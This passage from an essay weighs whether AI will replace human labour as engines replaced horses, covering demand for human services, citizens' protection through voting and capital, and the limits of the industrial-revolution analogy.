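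Lists of abilities that machines will never have, or won't have soon, have aged badly. In 1983 Leontief thought creative imagination was the only human faculty that machines seemed unable to replace. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that people were still better than machines at finding useful new ideas in most fields. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee correctly predicted that machines would not take over from human labour within ten years.

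Their strongest argument is that people often want another person to provide a service, even when a machine could. People pay to watch athletes and actors, go back to a bar because they like the staff, and work harder for a coach than for an exercise video. Korinek gives the examples of psychotherapists, childcare workers and religious counsellors.

It is unclear how many jobs this preference can support. If other goods became very cheap, people could spend most of their income on human company and attention, much as they spent more on manufactured goods and services when food became cheap. But a customer who prefers a human therapist at equal prices may choose differently if the machine costs a hundredth as much. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves see a real possibility that demand for human labor will be too low. In that case, they argue, people could still protect themselves in ways horses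 could not, by voting and owning capital. Their model is Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

### How far the analogy can be trusted

The industrial revolution happened once. It spread from Britain to other countries, but they copied existing machines, so they do not count as independent trials. A single case is not enough to calculate how often a new kind of machine changes an economy's growth rate.

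A different comparison would also give a different forecast. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons on its dangers, with the industrial revolution on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones on how it spreads. Makrehchi argues that societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval, so history contains no true singularity, meaning a change so abrupt that existing laws and institutions stop working. One example is the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. That exchange killed most of the native population of the Americas, so whether societies absorbed it depends on which societies are meant.

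Brain work also has no physical unit like the one for engine power. Watt sold engines by the horsepower, which is about 746 watts. A labourer can keep up roughly 75 watts through a working day, so a ten-horsepower engine did the work of about a hundred labourers, and a mill owner could compare its cost with theirs. Ten engines deliver ten times as much power as one, but ten average mathematicians are not equivalent to one great one. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can't do an accountant's job. Time horizons are the closest thing AI has to horsepower, but they depend on the choice of tasks.

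Machines have only partly replaced muscle. Engines replaced strength, which is easy to measure and to supply in bulk, but cooks, nurses, plumbers and hairdressers still work with their hands. AI's progress has so far followed a similar pattern, with the fastest gains on tasks that a program can check and much weaker results on research judgment. Dexterity has kept its value for more than two centuries because engineers found it so hard to build, and nobody knows whether judgment will prove as hard.
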